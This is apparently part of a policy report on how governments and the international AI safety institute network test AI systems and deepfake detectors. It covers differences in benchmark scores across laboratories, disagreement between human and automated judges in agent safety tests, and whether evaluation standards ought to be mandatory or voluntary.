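The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, worked with the tax authority, the Alan Turing Institute and other partners to create a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors. Neither AISI nor BSI leads the government's work on testing these tools. In the UK Government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, ministers promised consistent standards for assessing all types of detection tool. According to the government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, testers try the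 tools on practical problems such as impersonation, fraud and sexual images made without consent, to find where they work and where they need to improve.

This approach starts from what users need. A bank that checks callers' voices and a police unit that examines abusive images face different fakes, and their errors have different consequences, so separate results would help them more than a single overall score. NIST mostly groups the tests in its challenges by medium or technique instead.

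The government also funded a challenge that Microsoft hosted. CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* describes benchmark tests followed by a live event in January 2026. More than 350 people, including police and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, had to separate real from fake material under time pressure. Unlike a score on stored files, such an event can show whether people can use a tool in an emergency.

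In February 2026 the evaluation was unfinished. The government said the results would "set new standards for industry", but it had not published error rates or a pass mark, or described a duty to meet the standards. Any such standards would have no more force than NIST's advice unless BSI adopted them or a buyer or regulator required them.

### Singapore and Japan

Singapore has put much of its effort into testing finished applications. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes a starter kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications built on language models, and Singapore's testers use an open-source tool called Moonshot. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also advises on testing a whole AI system, not just the model inside it. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute's advice is that evaluators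 should build realistic test environments, measure how a system reached its result as well as the result itself, and combine fixed rules, language models and people as judges.

Japan has an AI Safety Institute, which publishes guidance on what to evaluate and how to attack a model in tests. Both countries have worked with NIST on *crosswalks*, documents that match their guidance to the AI RMF. A company that has followed one framework can use a crosswalk to see what the other would add. The crosswalks match topics and terms, so they don't show that two laboratories would get the same result from the same model. The international network that includes both countries has directly examined whether laboratories' results agree.

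### What the joint tests found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first joint test in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone could download. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the aim was to compare methods, so it didn't matter much that some benchmarks were probably saturated.

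On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams shared their code and transcripts, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final answer. After correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

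The gap was wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Institute | GSM8K after correction | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples and basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning |

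The American and British scores for SQuAD2.0 had margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4 points, so chance can't explain the 9.4-point difference between them. Neither margin allowed for the tester's choice of prompt, which had a much larger effect. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt.

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) introduced the second exercise, which examined whether results change with the language of the test. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it. The third exercise tested agents and was the network's largest, with nine participants. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The US center didn't take part, but the participants used its version of the hacking benchmark Cybench.

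Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and human judges and two language models assessed whether each agent had behaved safely. The human judges passed one agent on about 46% of tasks on average and the other on about 23%. With 156 tasks per language and one run of each, a 46% pass rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way, which is too wide to rank languages that differ by a few points.

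The automated judges were a larger problem. One disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Both were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges treated it as harmless. If people pass 46 of 100 runs, and a judge fails 4 of those and passes 16 of the others, the judge would report a pass rate of 58% and the agent would look safer than it was.

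The UK led the cybersecurity part, where testers gave two models up to ten attempts at each task and varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting did. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process barely helped, and running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty.

Faults in the test itself also caused some failures. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. Some of those runs would probably have failed anyway, because a better model could have worked around the fault, but a score that isn't adjusted for such faults may underestimate what a model can do.

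The write-up is inconsistent about how a setting that makes output more random affected two models. In the detailed analysis, the setting reduced the success of "Model E" and hardly affected "Model F", but the summary of findings reverses the two models. A reader who followed only the summary's advice would adjust the wrong model.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and the UK's new role as coordinator. The center hosted the meeting, and NIST said the center would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

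NAAIMES members have since included some of these lessons in their advice on benchmarks, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), but left most of the problems specific to testing agents for later. UK AISI says the network will give agents particular attention in its next round of guidance. All of this guidance is voluntary for members.

### Mandatory and voluntary standards

Content labelling is the best argument for mandatory standards, because a missing label is informative only when nearly every AI service adds labels. China made labelling mandatory nationwide less than six months after publishing its rules, and it required platforms to preserve the labels. The available evidence doesn't show how many AI-generated items carry them or whether fewer people are deceived.

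A binding law can also speed up work on voluntary standards. The EU's deadlines pushed CEN and CENELEC to work faster, and the presumption of conformity gives companies a reason to use the standards. But the EU chose its dates before the standards existed and had to postpone the rules when the standards were late. Companies had to plan for requirements whose technical meaning was still unsettled, and people whom high-risk systems might harm will wait longer for protection.

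The joint tests are the best argument for keeping many model tests voluntary for now. If a regulator had required a score of at least 80 on SQuAD2.0, Llama would have passed in the American laboratory and failed in the British and Singaporean ones. A mandatory test would have to specify the prompt and the scoring software, but developers could then tune their models to that prompt. Voluntary guidance lets testers find such problems and change their methods before a company's right to sell a product depends on the score.

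The UK could start voluntary testing of deepfake detectors without waiting for a law, but a company with a poor detector has no general duty to take part or to publish its results. A mandatory standard, though, may require only what most companies can afford, as China's did when it left detection optional.

The choice therefore depends partly on what the standard covers. Inspectors can check a file for a required label and agree on the result, so a binding rule is practical even if the label doesn't stop every deception. Tests of an agent's safety are less ready for binding rules, because human and automated judges disagreed so often. The EU will face this difficulty when its standards on accuracy and robustness are finished. Once the Commission references them in the Official Journal, a product that follows a weak test method will get the same presumption of conformity as one that follows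 a good one.
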